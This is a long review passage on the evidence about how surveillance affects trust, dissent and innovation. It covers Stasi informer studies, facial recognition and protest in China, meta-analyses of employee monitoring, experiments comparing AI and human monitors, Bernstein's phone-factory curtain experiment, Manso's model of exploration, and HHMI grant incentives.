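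Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. But neighbouring counties also differed for purely local reasons. The average gap in informer density was 0.149 percentage points across a district border, only slightly more than the 0.121 between neighbours in the same district. To isolate the part of the gap that came from district policy, they predicted each county's density from the average of the other counties in its district and used only the predicted differences.

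The outcomes come from a survey that first interviewed East Germans in June 1990. Lichter and colleagues assigned people to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved, and followed them until 2010. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in surveillance, about 14 extra informers per 10,000 residents.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
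|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of those in work | €84 lower |

Some of these results depend heavily on the method. Across all counties, people from places with more informers trusted strangers slightly more, and they trusted strangers less only when neighbouring counties were compared. Lichter and colleagues suggest that the Stasi assigned more informers to counties with stronger civic life and better economic prospects, which would hide the damage in a comparison across all counties. Within the pairs of neighbouring counties, they found no link between informer density and turnout, unemployment or self-employment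 in the 1920s and 1930s, which supports the paired comparison. Their results also hardly changed when they accounted for political arrests, so the informers seem to have had an effect separate from that of more visible repression.

The estimate for self-employment is the least certain. It was not quite statistically significant by the usual standards in two stricter tests, and it fell nearly to zero in a smaller sample of people who answered all the questions about trust and politics.

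Lichter and colleagues also estimate that the Stasi could account for up to about half of the income gap between East and West Germany. They extrapolate from the effect of a modest difference between neighbouring counties to a country with no informers. The estimate is largely speculative because no county in the data had fewer than 12 informers per 10,000 residents.

The survey does not measure how much people dared to criticise the regime while it existed, but it is more informative about the lasting effects of surveillance. The model of Daymude and colleagues predicts that people will go straight back to saying what they want once nobody watches or punishes them. Yet people from heavily watched counties were less interested in politics from the first years after reunification, and the difference persisted into the 2000s. Discovering who had informed on them cannot be the whole explanation,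 because turnout was already lower in the 1990 elections, two years before citizens could ask to read their files. Long surveillance may change what people want to say, or whom they trust enough to say it to, but the model holds both constant.

The economic effects, on income and unemployment, became clear only in the mid-1990s. People from counties with one standard deviation more surveillance had 0.28 fewer years of education, which could explain about half of their lower income. Lichter and colleagues think a lack of trust made people less willing to invest in education. They point out that the effect was at least as large for those aged 16 to 29 in 1989, who could still have studied after the regime fell. But a 29-year-old whom the Stasi had kept out of university might have found it hard to start over, so direct exclusion may have mattered more than they allow. The effects were smaller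 among the survey respondents' children, who were born from 1974 onwards.

### The missing patents

In *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance*, an early version of the Stasi study, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2015) found that counties with one standard deviation fewer informers had about 2.4 more patents per 100,000 inhabitants in 2005, an increase of around 20%.

This result came from a county panel, not from the comparison of neighbours at district borders. The panel compares how each county's patenting changed between the years before the Second World War and the years after reunification. This method removes permanent differences between counties, and it also controls for region, size and industry. But it cannot rule out that some other change during the 60 years in between affected both the number of informers and later inventiveness.

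Fear of trying something new also does not explain the timing well. Patents in the heavily watched counties began to fall behind only in 1997, not in the first years after reunification, when memories of the Stasi were freshest. The delay fits better with a slow process, such as lower education or the departure of skilled workers. The county data cannot distinguish people who stopped inventing from inventors who moved away, and the 2015 paper reports larger population losses in counties with more informers. However, the 2019 version, which follows individuals, finds no significant effect on whether people left their county.

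The 2019 version does not include patents among its main results. The abstract of the final article, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021), lists lower trust, income and self-employment and higher unemployment, but does not mention patents. The evidence that the Stasi reduced innovation is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it reduced trust. Workplace field experiments test more directly whether being watched discourages people from trying new methods.

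### Facial recognition and protest in China

The Stasi bugged telephones, but it relied mainly on informers to find out what ordinary people said and did. Cameras with facial recognition can pick out individuals in a crowd without an informer. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Chinese authorities buy this technology in response to unrest and whether it works.

One study matched 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of events in the news, with government purchasing records. The records include about 28,000 contracts between AI companies and public security agencies such as the police. After unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, its agencies bought more facial recognition, mostly in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that had acquired more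 of the technology later hired fewer police and moved towards more skilled desk jobs.

Showing that the technology reduces unrest is harder. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used changes in the weather, which affect the likelihood of unrest but are outside police control. Weather that favors unrest led to less of it in prefectures that had already accumulated more facial recognition for public security. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This suggests that the effect comes from policing and not from the general wealth or modernity of places that buy AI.

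The result is good evidence that facial recognition helps a government contain protest, but it does not show how. The police may have arrested organisers beforehand, or there may have been a chilling effect, with people staying at home because they expected the cameras to identify them. The measure also covers only events that reached the news. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and they found similar numbers in data from Radio Free Asia, but neither source would capture a complaint that someone decided not to make. They also say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

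Beraja and colleagues reported findings on innovation that seem to contradict the Stasi study. They looked at companies that won a first contract from a public security agency in a place with recent unrest. Within two years, these companies were producing about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. The growth included software for ordinary commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts did not appear to suffer. The increase in software was also larger than for companies that won contracts from other public bodies in similar places, so having a government customer does not seem to fully explain it.

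Data is probably part of the explanation. In 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Few private customers could offer a developer data on that scale.

However, the companies in this study sell surveillance, whereas the East Germans in the Stasi study lived under it. Both results can be true. Karpa and colleagues argue that censorship and surveillance generally hold back research by restricting information and researchers' freedom to choose their own questions, while the data that surveillance produces can speed up work on AI. The count of software products also includes major upgrades, and Beraja and colleagues describe most of the products as small inventions. Their study refutes the claim that surveillance always suppresses innovation, but it provides no evidence that the people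 under surveillance became more inventive, or even stayed as inventive as before.

Governments with far smaller technology industries can import these systems. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises an article by the journalist Stephen Kafeero about Uganda, where the government used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei to crack down on opponents after protests. The government was also considering connecting the system to the tax authority and the immigration department. Such links could give it more ways to punish protesters, such as tax audits or trouble at the border, and would make it harder for them to prove that the protest was the reason. Local organisations called for a ban, with little success. The account does not measure how many Ugandans stayed away from later protests.

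### What carries over to democracies and employers

Lichter and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to modern surveillance. The Stasi recruited people's friends and co-workers, which gave everyone a reason to distrust those around them. Software that intercepts messages involves no such betrayal, so it may damage trust between individuals less, although it could still reduce trust in the institution that runs it. By the same reasoning, an office where staff report each other's remarks would resemble East Germany more closely than one where only a program reads what they write.

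Differences in punishment matter at least as much. A democratic government that punishes lawful criticism has to answer to courts, the press and voters, and an employer cannot imprison anyone. In the model, this lower severity means that fewer people should censor themselves at the same level of surveillance. But severity also depends on the person. Dismissal may be a nuisance for an engineer with three job offers, while a colleague whose visa depends on the job could have to leave the country. The same monitoring system may therefore silence the colleague without affecting the engineer.

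Employers can also watch people more thoroughly than most governments can. A company can record everything staff do on its computers, and it may be able to dismiss them for remarks that a democratic state could not punish. If so, many offices are closer than most countries to the model's case of perfect surveillance.

The model assumes that the authority wants as little dissent as possible, and this is the assumption that applies least well to companies. A government may be content if people stop complaining, but a company that never hears about a faulty product will eventually be harmed by it. Such a company has a reason to care whether punishment is uniform or proportional. The model implies that if any unauthorised remark can lead to dismissal, people with moderate concerns will keep quiet and only the angriest will speak. Managers could then easily conclude that all their critics are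 extremists.

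## Electronic and AI monitoring of employees

Most employers monitor their staff hoping to improve their work. Their software counts keystrokes and calls, records screens and locations, and increasingly scans messages. Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring since the 1980s, mostly in call centres and university laboratories. They have measured its effects on performance and stress far more often than on what people dare to say.

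### Small average effects

Two teams have used meta-analysis to combine the results of these studies into overall estimates. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 233 results from 70 groups of people, each expressed as a correlation, r, between monitoring and an outcome such as stress. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

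| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval | How often a monitored employee scores higher than an unmonitored one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 44% |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 56% |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 49% |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 55% |

The last column shows how often a randomly chosen monitored employee would score higher than a randomly chosen unmonitored one. If monitoring made no difference, the figure would be 50%. The percentages assume that the two groups are equally large and that scores follow a bell curve.

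Effects of this size are hard to notice in any one person. Monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between employees (the correlation of 0.11, squared, is 0.012). Siegel and colleagues argue that the effects still matter because many people work under monitoring for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but the pooled correlations do not show whether the stress builds up or people get used to being watched.

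The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in workplaces and zero in laboratories. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the harm, since a task such as putting wooden pegs in a box for five minutes doesn't put participants' salaries at risk. But simple, repetitive jobs are the easiest for employers to monitor and may be stressful anyway, so the jobs themselves could account for some of the workplace correlation.

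The average effect of monitoring on performance is close to zero, but the effect varies between studies, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.10. If the true effects follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with better performance in nearly half of settings and worse performance in the rest. Siegel and colleagues mention a field experiment in which monitored airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a target. They also cite Stanton and Julian, who found that employees concentrate on the monitored parts of their work and neglect the rest. Few employers count warnings to colleagues or admissions of error, so these could become less common while measured output rises.

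Counterproductive work behaviour means voluntarily breaking an organisation's norms, for example by slacking off, wasting materials or humiliating colleagues. Employers monitor staff partly to deter this behaviour, so a positive correlation between the two is the opposite of what they intend. Siegel and colleagues suggest that staff retaliate because they see monitoring as a sign of distrust. However, in all but one of the studies, which took place in a laboratory, managers may have introduced monitoring because staff were already misbehaving. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that monitoring causes misconduct, but it gives no support to the claim that monitoring reduces misconduct overall. The definition is also broad enough to cover an unauthorised warning to a regulator, so a fall in norm-breaking would not always be a gain.

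*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the second meta-analysis, covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. It found that monitoring correlated with more stress (0.19) and slightly better task performance (0.11). The final version, published in 2022, covers 94 samples and 23,461 people. It still finds more stress but no evidence that monitoring improves performance, so the two teams agree on the main points.

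### Purpose, intrusiveness and openness

Employers use evaluative monitoring to decide pay, promotion or discipline, and developmental monitoring to give people feedback they can use to improve. They may also monitor for safety or record-keeping, or without giving a reason. In the 2020 analysis, task performance was slightly better under evaluative monitoring (0.08) and clearly better under monitoring for safety or administration (0.20). Monitoring without a stated purpose brought no improvement (−0.05, with an interval that includes zero).

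The result for safety monitoring may depend on a small set of studies. Monitoring of the person, such as video or location tracking, was also associated with better task performance (0.19), while monitoring of the task itself was not (0.01). Ravid and colleagues had expected monitoring of the person to be more intrusive. The safety group contained 10 samples with 1,848 people, the person group contained 11 samples with 2,066 people, and their estimates are almost identical, so the two groups may largely consist of the same studies.

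Researchers have hardly tested developmental monitoring, although it seems like the obvious remedy for stress. The 2020 analysis found three samples that measured its effect on attitudes, two on performance and none on stress. The estimated effect on attitudes was favourable, at 0.20, but far too uncertain to rely on.

A more recent survey, *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025), followed 223 employees in China at two points in time. Both developmental and preventive monitoring were associated with better job performance, partly because monitored employees had more confidence in their own abilities. The employees were not randomly assigned to a kind of monitoring, so the survey does not settle whether monitoring improves performance. Well-run companies may both monitor more and employ more confident people.

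The evidence on invasiveness is somewhat better, because some experiments compare a more invasive system with a less invasive one. Ravid and colleagues call monitoring more invasive if it covers more kinds of behaviour, singles out individuals instead of reporting on a group, or gives staff less control over it. More invasive systems were associated with worse attitudes (−0.17) and worse performance (−0.22), though the performance figure comes from only six samples. Staff thought monitoring was fairer when they had more control over how and when it happened (0.26).

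Employees who knew more about how their employer monitored them were more satisfied (0.38) and felt more supported (0.37), which were among the largest correlations in the analysis. It is less clear that openness reduces stress, because only two studies examined that link. Monitored employees had higher stress whether or not the employer gave a reason, and whether the recording was continuous or occasional.

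Siegel and colleagues also found that the link between monitoring and lower job satisfaction was stronger when monitoring came with performance targets (−0.25, compared with −0.08 without them), but only two samples had targets. Feedback seemed to make monitoring much more stressful. Monitoring with feedback had a correlation of 0.27 with stress, compared with −0.02 without it.

This difference seems to contradict the case for developmental monitoring, which consists of feedback, but it may have little to do with feedback. All 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces, where stress was higher in general.

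Both analyses also cover an older kind of monitoring. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, long before software could judge the tone of a text. Ravid and colleagues rank the monitoring of thoughts and feelings, including the content of personal emails, as the most invasive kind, and note that few studies have examined it. The figures above mostly reflect the effects of machines counting things. An AI that reads messages might have larger effects, but we cannot tell from these meta-analyses.

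### Fewer ideas with an AI watching

Employers can now use software for tasks that used to require a supervisor, such as deciding whether someone is contributing enough to a discussion. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared reactions to AI and human monitors in four experiments.

First, 107 Americans recalled one occasion when an AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. On seven-point scales, they remembered less autonomy under the AI (2.81 versus 3.32) and a stronger wish to resist, for instance by gaming the system (3.54 versus 2.93). The comparison is rough because the two memories could come from quite different situations, such as an online exam and a chat with a supervisor.

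The second experiment monitored 157 students on Zoom. In small groups, they spent a few minutes thinking of themes for a theme park. The researchers told some groups that an AI was monitoring them and others that a research assistant was. The AI was actually a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received the same complaint that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to think of attractions for one part of the park. Those with the AI monitor came up with 6.07 on average, 27% fewer than the 8.37 from those with the human monitor.

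However, the human assistant had come into the online room to deliver the complaint aloud, while the AI account had been there throughout and sent text. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in a third experiment with 117 participants, in which both monitors appeared as a name without video, stayed for the whole session and wrote the same message. Participants monitored by the AI averaged 6.18 ideas, 20% fewer than the 7.74 from those monitored by a human. The difference was statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from almost zero to nearly three ideas.

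Neither experiment included unmonitored students, so the AI may have discouraged people from thinking up ideas, or the human may have encouraged them. Schlund and Zitek expected the loss of autonomy to explain the difference. Participants felt less autonomous under the AI, but those who felt less autonomous did not produce fewer ideas, so the cause remains unknown.

The students may have thought the AI was wrong. Groups received the complaint regardless of how many ideas they had produced, and one student objected that it "wasn't that accurate, I was trying to write a lot of things". People may take an unfair remark as encouragement when it comes from a human assistant and as a malfunction when it comes from a machine. If so, a more accurate AI would do less damage.

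The experiments also counted ideas without rating their originality, so a student who listed eight ordinary rides would score higher than one who invented three strange ones. The students lost nothing by suggesting a bad ride, unlike the workers in Ethan Bernstein's phone factory experiment, who had production quotas to meet. The results are therefore better evidence about effort than about exploration (trying methods whose value is unknown).

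### When people prefer the machine

Raveendhran and Fast (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion three years earlier in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*. In five experiments with 3,499 participants in total, people accepted tracking more readily if only an algorithm analysed the data. All scores in the table are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Participants and situation | Measure | Algorithm | Human |
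|---|---|---|---|
| 117 students choosing an app to track them during a test | Willingness to accept | 5.10 | 3.81 |
| 215 business students comparing job offers from companies that use tracking badges | Likelihood of taking the job | 3.54 | 2.66 |
| 1,101 employed adults imagining a badge that tracks their social interactions at work | Willingness to accept | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| 1,063 adults imagining a similar badge | Expected motivation from the work itself | 4.91 | 4.73 (stranger), 4.64 (co-worker) |
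| 1,003 adults imagining an optional smartwatch in a call centre | Willingness to accept | 3.81 | 3.30 |

The students in the first experiment believed their choice would count, and 79% chose the algorithm for a test they were to take later that week. The business students expected that at the company with the algorithm they would worry less about what others thought of them and therefore feel more autonomous. In the smartwatch experiment, people also thought the algorithm's feedback would be more trustworthy and less biased. This explained part of their preference, but the fear of being judged still mattered when the analysis took trust into account.

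Most participants did not like either kind of tracking much. Average willingness to accept it was below the midpoint of the scale in every experiment except the first. The fourth experiment included a company without monitoring, where expected motivation was 5.24. Compared with that company, tracking by an algorithm lowered expected motivation a little over half as much as tracking by a co-worker did. About 82% of participants liked the situation at the company without monitoring, compared with 47% under the algorithm and about 41% under a human.

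### Being judged and being misread

The purpose of the monitoring may explain some of the difference between the two sets of experiments, but not all of it. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people mind an algorithm less when it offers them information than when it evaluates them, and most of the products that Raveendhran and Fast described gave users feedback. In their third experiment, however, Raveendhran and Fast told half of the participants that the company would use the badge data only for feedback, and the other half that it would use them for business and personnel decisions. Even the second group accepted the algorithm more readily than the human (2.91, compared with 2.59).

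In their fourth experiment, Schlund and Zitek only asked people to imagine a job, as Raveendhran and Fast usually did, and an AI evaluator still made them expect less autonomy. So the possibility that people might like the idea of an algorithm but dislike the experience doesn't fully explain the papers' different results either, though it would fit the theme park experiments, where the AI interrupted the students.

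The kind of behaviour being observed is a more likely explanation. The badges tracked social interactions, and many people would be embarrassed if a colleague in human resources studied how they talked to others. Schlund and Zitek's participants had to produce ideas or imagine selling things by phone, tasks that are hard to evaluate well without understanding the context. A salesperson might spend ten minutes calming an angry customer and fear that software will record only a long call without a sale.

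People may have two fears, that a human will think badly of them and that a machine will misread them. An algorithm relieves the first fear and adds to the second. Raveendhran and Fast cite work by Newman, Fast and Harmon in which people found evaluation by algorithms reductionist and unfair, so Fast's research supports both parts of this account. The smartwatch experiment fits it only in part. The algorithm reduced the feeling of being judged by 0.71 points when the watch tracked health and by 0.36 when it tracked behaviour at work, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the algorithm increased people's willingness to accept the watch by about the same amount in both cases.

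If the account is right, AI monitoring of messages is particularly bad, because a sarcastic remark about a product launch is easy to misread and the employee's job may depend on how someone reads it. The employee also still faces human judgement, since a company that uses AI to search messages will normally show the flagged ones to a manager or an investigator. Raveendhran and Fast compared human involvement with tracking by technology alone, and left other combinations of the two to future research. Their finding that people feel less judged by algorithms should not reassure an employer that shows managers what its algorithm flags.

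### A promise to use the data only for feedback

Schlund and Zitek's fourth experiment tested the effect of the monitoring's purpose. They asked 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales at a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person would do the analysis, and that the aim was either to evaluate them or to give them developmental feedback.

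| Purpose and monitor | Perceived autonomy (1 to 7) | Intention to quit (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by an algorithm | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Evaluation by a person | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Feedback from an algorithm | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Feedback from a person | 3.03 | 4.55 |

When monitoring was used for evaluation, people expected less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person. They were also slightly more inclined to quit, although this difference was not quite statistically significant. When monitoring was used for feedback, algorithmic monitoring did at least as well as human monitoring.

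If an employer that evaluates its staff by algorithm replaced the algorithm with a person, perceived autonomy would rise by 0.36 points and the intention to quit would fall by 0.28. If it kept the algorithm but used it only for feedback, autonomy would rise by 0.69 and the intention to quit would fall by 0.86. The employer's use of the results mattered more to these participants than whether a person or an algorithm listened to the calls.

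Raveendhran and Fast found a smaller benefit. Reading an explicit promise that the company would not use the badge data for business or personnel decisions raised participants' willingness to accept tracking by 0.30 points. The two experiments measured different things, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but neither suggests that a developmental purpose makes people welcome monitoring.

Participants in an imaginary job also have no reason to doubt what the researchers tell them. Real employees know that the same recording can serve either purpose. An employer that stores sales calls for training can search them again when choosing whom to dismiss. In Schlund and Zitek's example, a cyclist whose step-counting smartwatch misses a bike ride can ignore the error if the count is only for personal use, but not if an insurance discount depends on it. For the promise to work as it did in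 the experiment, staff would need to trust a purpose limitation, a rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another.

### Speaking up and admitting mistakes

None of these nine experiments measured whistleblowing or error reporting, and neither was a main outcome in the two meta-analyses. The closest outcome in Ravid and colleagues' analysis is contextual performance, which covers helpful behaviour beyond a person's formal duties. Monitored employees did about as much of it as others (−0.01). More invasive monitoring seemed to reduce it (−0.19), and the 2020 paper warns employers about this, but the confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 0.13. Even a reliable estimate would not distinguish a drop in fault reporting from a drop in other help, such as covering colleagues' shifts.

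Schlund and Zitek recorded one kind of dissent when they invited participants to comment on the study after the theme park tasks. In the second experiment, 31% of those monitored by AI criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of those monitored by a human. In the third, seven of the 60 monitored by AI did so, and none of the 57 monitored by a human. Schlund and Zitek count this criticism as resistance, but it is also the opposite of a chilling effect, because participants spoke up more when the monitor was an AI.

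That may be partly because complaining about a research assistant is ruder than complaining about software, so students in the human condition may have been too polite to write down their objections. The students' situation also differed from that of an employee who criticises an AI system to the manager who bought it, because the researchers had asked for comments and had little power over them.

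For error reporting, the most relevant evidence comes from research on interviews. Raveendhran and Fast cite a study by Lucas and colleagues in which people were more willing to disclose sensitive information in a clinical interview if they believed the virtual interviewer was automated. In another study they cite, people preferred a human interviewer for less sensitive subjects and a virtual one for more sensitive subjects. A nurse might likewise find it easier to tell a chatbot about a wrong dose than to tell a supervisor, though probably not if the supervisor received the transcript. But people in these studies chose what to reveal, whereas monitoring software collects information that employees never meant to report.

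## Trying new methods under observation: a phone factory and research grants

New methods often fail, and a manager who sees the failure may blame the person who took the risk. If people avoid new methods because someone is watching, their employer loses the improvements they would have found. The theme park experiments and East German patent records could not show whether this happens. A factory in China provides more direct evidence, because researchers worked alongside the employees being observed and saw what those employees hid.

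### Faster methods that managers did not see

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a plant in southern China that was then the second largest mobile phone factory in the world. Its 14,000 employees worked on open floors several football fields long. Hat colours showed each worker's job and rank, and whiteboards displayed each line's hourly output. Managers wanted to spot good ideas quickly and copy them on other lines.

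Bernstein would have stood out as a foreigner, so three Chinese-born students joined the lines as ordinary recruits. Only three senior managers knew who they were. During breaks, the students went to an office on another floor and dictated what they had seen.

Their colleagues soon taught them faster methods, and told them to stop using them whenever a manager or customer came near. One job was to attach bar-code stickers to small metal covers and scan them. Workers were officially supposed to apply the stickers one at a time and later take every circuit board out of its rack again for scanning. Instead, they scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll, then stuck them onto a whole tray of covers. One student estimated that workers could apply the stickers at least four times faster this way.

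The open layout made hiding easier. Workers could recognise a manager's hat from far away, and staff who carried materials around the building passed on warnings. When a manager approached, workers switched to the official methods and production slowed. Bernstein calls this a reverse Hawthorne effect, after the American factory studies of the 1920s in which workers supposedly improved because researchers were observing them.

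The workers had little to gain from speed. The factory paid a flat rate per shift, and a line that met its quota early stood waiting. Punishment was also mild, as the students saw nothing worse than a few warnings. Workers kept quiet largely because explaining a better method took more effort than hiding it. Every line had a suggestion box that stayed empty. A trainer with nine years at the factory said that people on the lines knew what worked but lacked the data managers asked for.

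This was only partly a chilling effect, because the workers kept using their methods in secret. The factory lost the time they spent keeping watch and hiding the methods, and the chance to copy them elsewhere. Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014), an article on Bernstein's research, adds that employees who feel exposed sometimes stop experimenting altogether.

### Curtains around two lines

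Ten months later, Bernstein returned, planning to test the effect of more transparency. Engineers hung a curtain between two lines to keep them from influencing each other, and a worker told one of the embedded students that the workers could be much more productive if curtains closed off the whole line. Bernstein tested that instead.

By then the lines in the study were making plug-in data cards that connect computers to mobile networks. Bernstein chose two of the 16 lines at random and surrounded them with curtains for five months. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, so four of the 32 crews worked in private. The table shows the average number of defect-free cards per hour.

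| Lines | Before the curtains | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| Without curtains | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The curtained lines gained 24.9 cards an hour, or 11.5%, relative to the others. Estimates that allow for lasting differences between individual lines are lower, at 14.5 to 16.7 cards, or about 7 to 8%. The strictest test uses only one average per crew from before the curtains and one from after, because treating thousands of hourly readings from a few crews as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. It gives a gain of 21.2 cards, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 40. The curtains probably raised output, but it is unclear by how much.

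Workers might have tried harder just because they felt special. To check this, Bernstein looked at the night shift, which believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. Output rose more at night (from 211.7 to 246.9) than during the day (from 220.1 to 233.1), which counts against that explanation. The check is imperfect because crews swapped shifts about once a month, so each crew soon worked days behind the curtain too.

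Behind the curtains, workers swapped places to clear bottlenecks and learned their neighbours' jobs. Some of the software displayed error messages in English, which few of them could read, so they used to stop and wait for an engineer. Workers on one line copied the messages down, translated them with an engineering manager's help, and posted the translations beside the computer. The students counted 16 innovations in the first week. Some were old ideas the workers hadn't had a chance to try, and others were new.

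In interviews, workers attributed the gain about equally to being able to adjust the line when something went wrong, being able to try new ideas, and working without interruptions or the need to hide. If they were right, trying new ideas accounts for only about 8 of the 25 extra cards per hour, though the output data cannot confirm that split. The experiment is therefore better evidence that close observation wastes workers' effort than that it stops them from inventing new methods.

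Some of the gain may also have come from extra staff, because Bernstein measured output per line, not per worker. In the first study, one student counted 17 people at 13 stations meant for one worker each. The surplus workers had to leave whenever an important visitor came, but a curtain would have hidden them and let them stay.

Bernstein could not remove the curtains to see whether output fell, because the busy season had started and the factory then reorganised its lines. The study also covers only one site and four curtained crews. The curtains gave each crew privacy as a group, but workers inside could see each other as well as before, and talked more. Bernstein cites research by Mas and Moretti in which supermarket cashiers worked faster when more productive colleagues could see them, so hiding individuals from their own team might lower output.

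### A worked example of exploration

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models the choice between old and new methods mathematically. In each of two periods, a worker uses a known method or tries a new one, and the attempt either succeeds or fails.

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new one may be good, with a success rate of 0.9, or bad, with a success rate of 0.2. The worker thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it is good, so its average chance of success on the first try is

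0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

Someone who cared only about the first period would stay with the known method. But the first try also provides information. If it succeeds, the probability that the method is good rises to 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75, and the chance of succeeding again is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. If it fails, the method is probably bad, with a chance of success of only about 0.25 next time, so the worker goes back to the known method. The expected number of successes over the two periods is

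0.48 + 0.48 × 0.725 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 1.088

compared with 1.0 for using the known method twice.

In general, exploring pays if

m ≥ p − p × (s − p) ÷ (1 + s − p)

where p is the known method's chance of success, m is the new method's chance at the start, and s is its chance after one success. The right-hand side here is 0.408, and m is 0.48. The gap between 0.5 and 0.408 is what the information is worth in lost first-period success. It would be larger if the worker had more periods in which to use a good method.

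Suppose that a supervisor penalises workers who try the new method and fail in the first period. Let k be the size of the penalty, measured in successes. A worker who tries the new method expects to lose 0.52 × k, which outweighs the method's advantage of 0.088 if k is above about 0.17. A reprimand is therefore enough to make the worker stay with the known method if the worker minds it more than losing about a sixth of a success.

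To impose this penalty, the supervisor must know which method the worker used. In Manso's basic model the employer sees only successes and failures, so it could only punish all failures alike. Such a penalty would barely affect the worker's choice, because the known method also fails half the time. It would reduce the expected reward by 0.52 × k with the new method and 0.50 × k with the old one, so k would have to exceed 4.4 to make the worker switch to the old method. The table compares the worker's expected reward under several rules, with one point for each success. A worker who loses the job earns nothing in the second period.

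| What happens after a failure in the first period | Try the new method | Use the known method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.088 | 1.000 |
| Penalty of 0.2 for any failure | 0.984 | 0.900 |
| Penalty of 0.2 only for failing with the new method | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Dismissal for any failure | 0.828 | 0.750 |
| Dismissal only for failing with the new method | 0.828 | 1.000 |

With these numbers, even the threat of dismissal does not discourage exploration if the employer sees only results. Once monitoring reveals who departed from the approved method, a mild penalty is enough to discourage it. Workers at the phone factory said they often solved problems on the line by departing from the posted instructions, but an outsider who caught them would blame the problem on the departure. Bernstein's *Making Transparency Transparent*, a review of management theory, describes a general shift from observing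 organisations' results to observing individuals' activities in detail, which makes such blame possible.

However, an employer can use the same information to encourage exploration. Manso points out that an employer with some evidence of what people did can pay them partly for the attempt. An employer who sees only a failure cannot tell whether someone experimented carefully or did little work, but a record of the work may show which.

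In the full model, the worker can also shirk. Rewarding all failure would encourage shirking, so the contract that best motivates exploration tolerates early failure and pays well for later success. In the example, two successes in a row happen 35% of the time if the worker explores and 25% otherwise. A bonus for two successes in a row therefore favours exploration, and the employer can pay it without watching how anyone works.

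### Howard Hughes and NIH grants

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised dropping the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi took the money and put nearly all of it into the third. Failure would probably have ended the funding, but the method worked and earned Capecchi a share of a Nobel prize in 2007.

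In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story but do not rely on it, because scientists whose risky projects failed rarely become famous. They compared NIH funding with that of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project. The institute funds "people, not projects". It appoints scientists for about five years, lets them change direction, and funds them for two more years if it does not renew their appointment.

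In Manso's terms, the institute tolerates early failure and rewards later success. About 16% of its scientists lost their appointment at the end of the first term, and those who had published more were no more likely to keep it. At the end of the second term 28% lost it, and those who had published more were more likely to stay.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but depended on ordinary grants. They estimated each person's chance of an appointment from factors such as career age, type of laboratory, and earlier NIH funding and highly cited papers. They left out 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the institute's appointees. For the first three results in the table, they also compared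 each scientist's output before and after the appointment.

| Type of paper | Howard Hughes scientists compared with similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Among the most cited 5% | 55% more |
| Among the most cited 1% | 97% more |
| Flops | 35% more |

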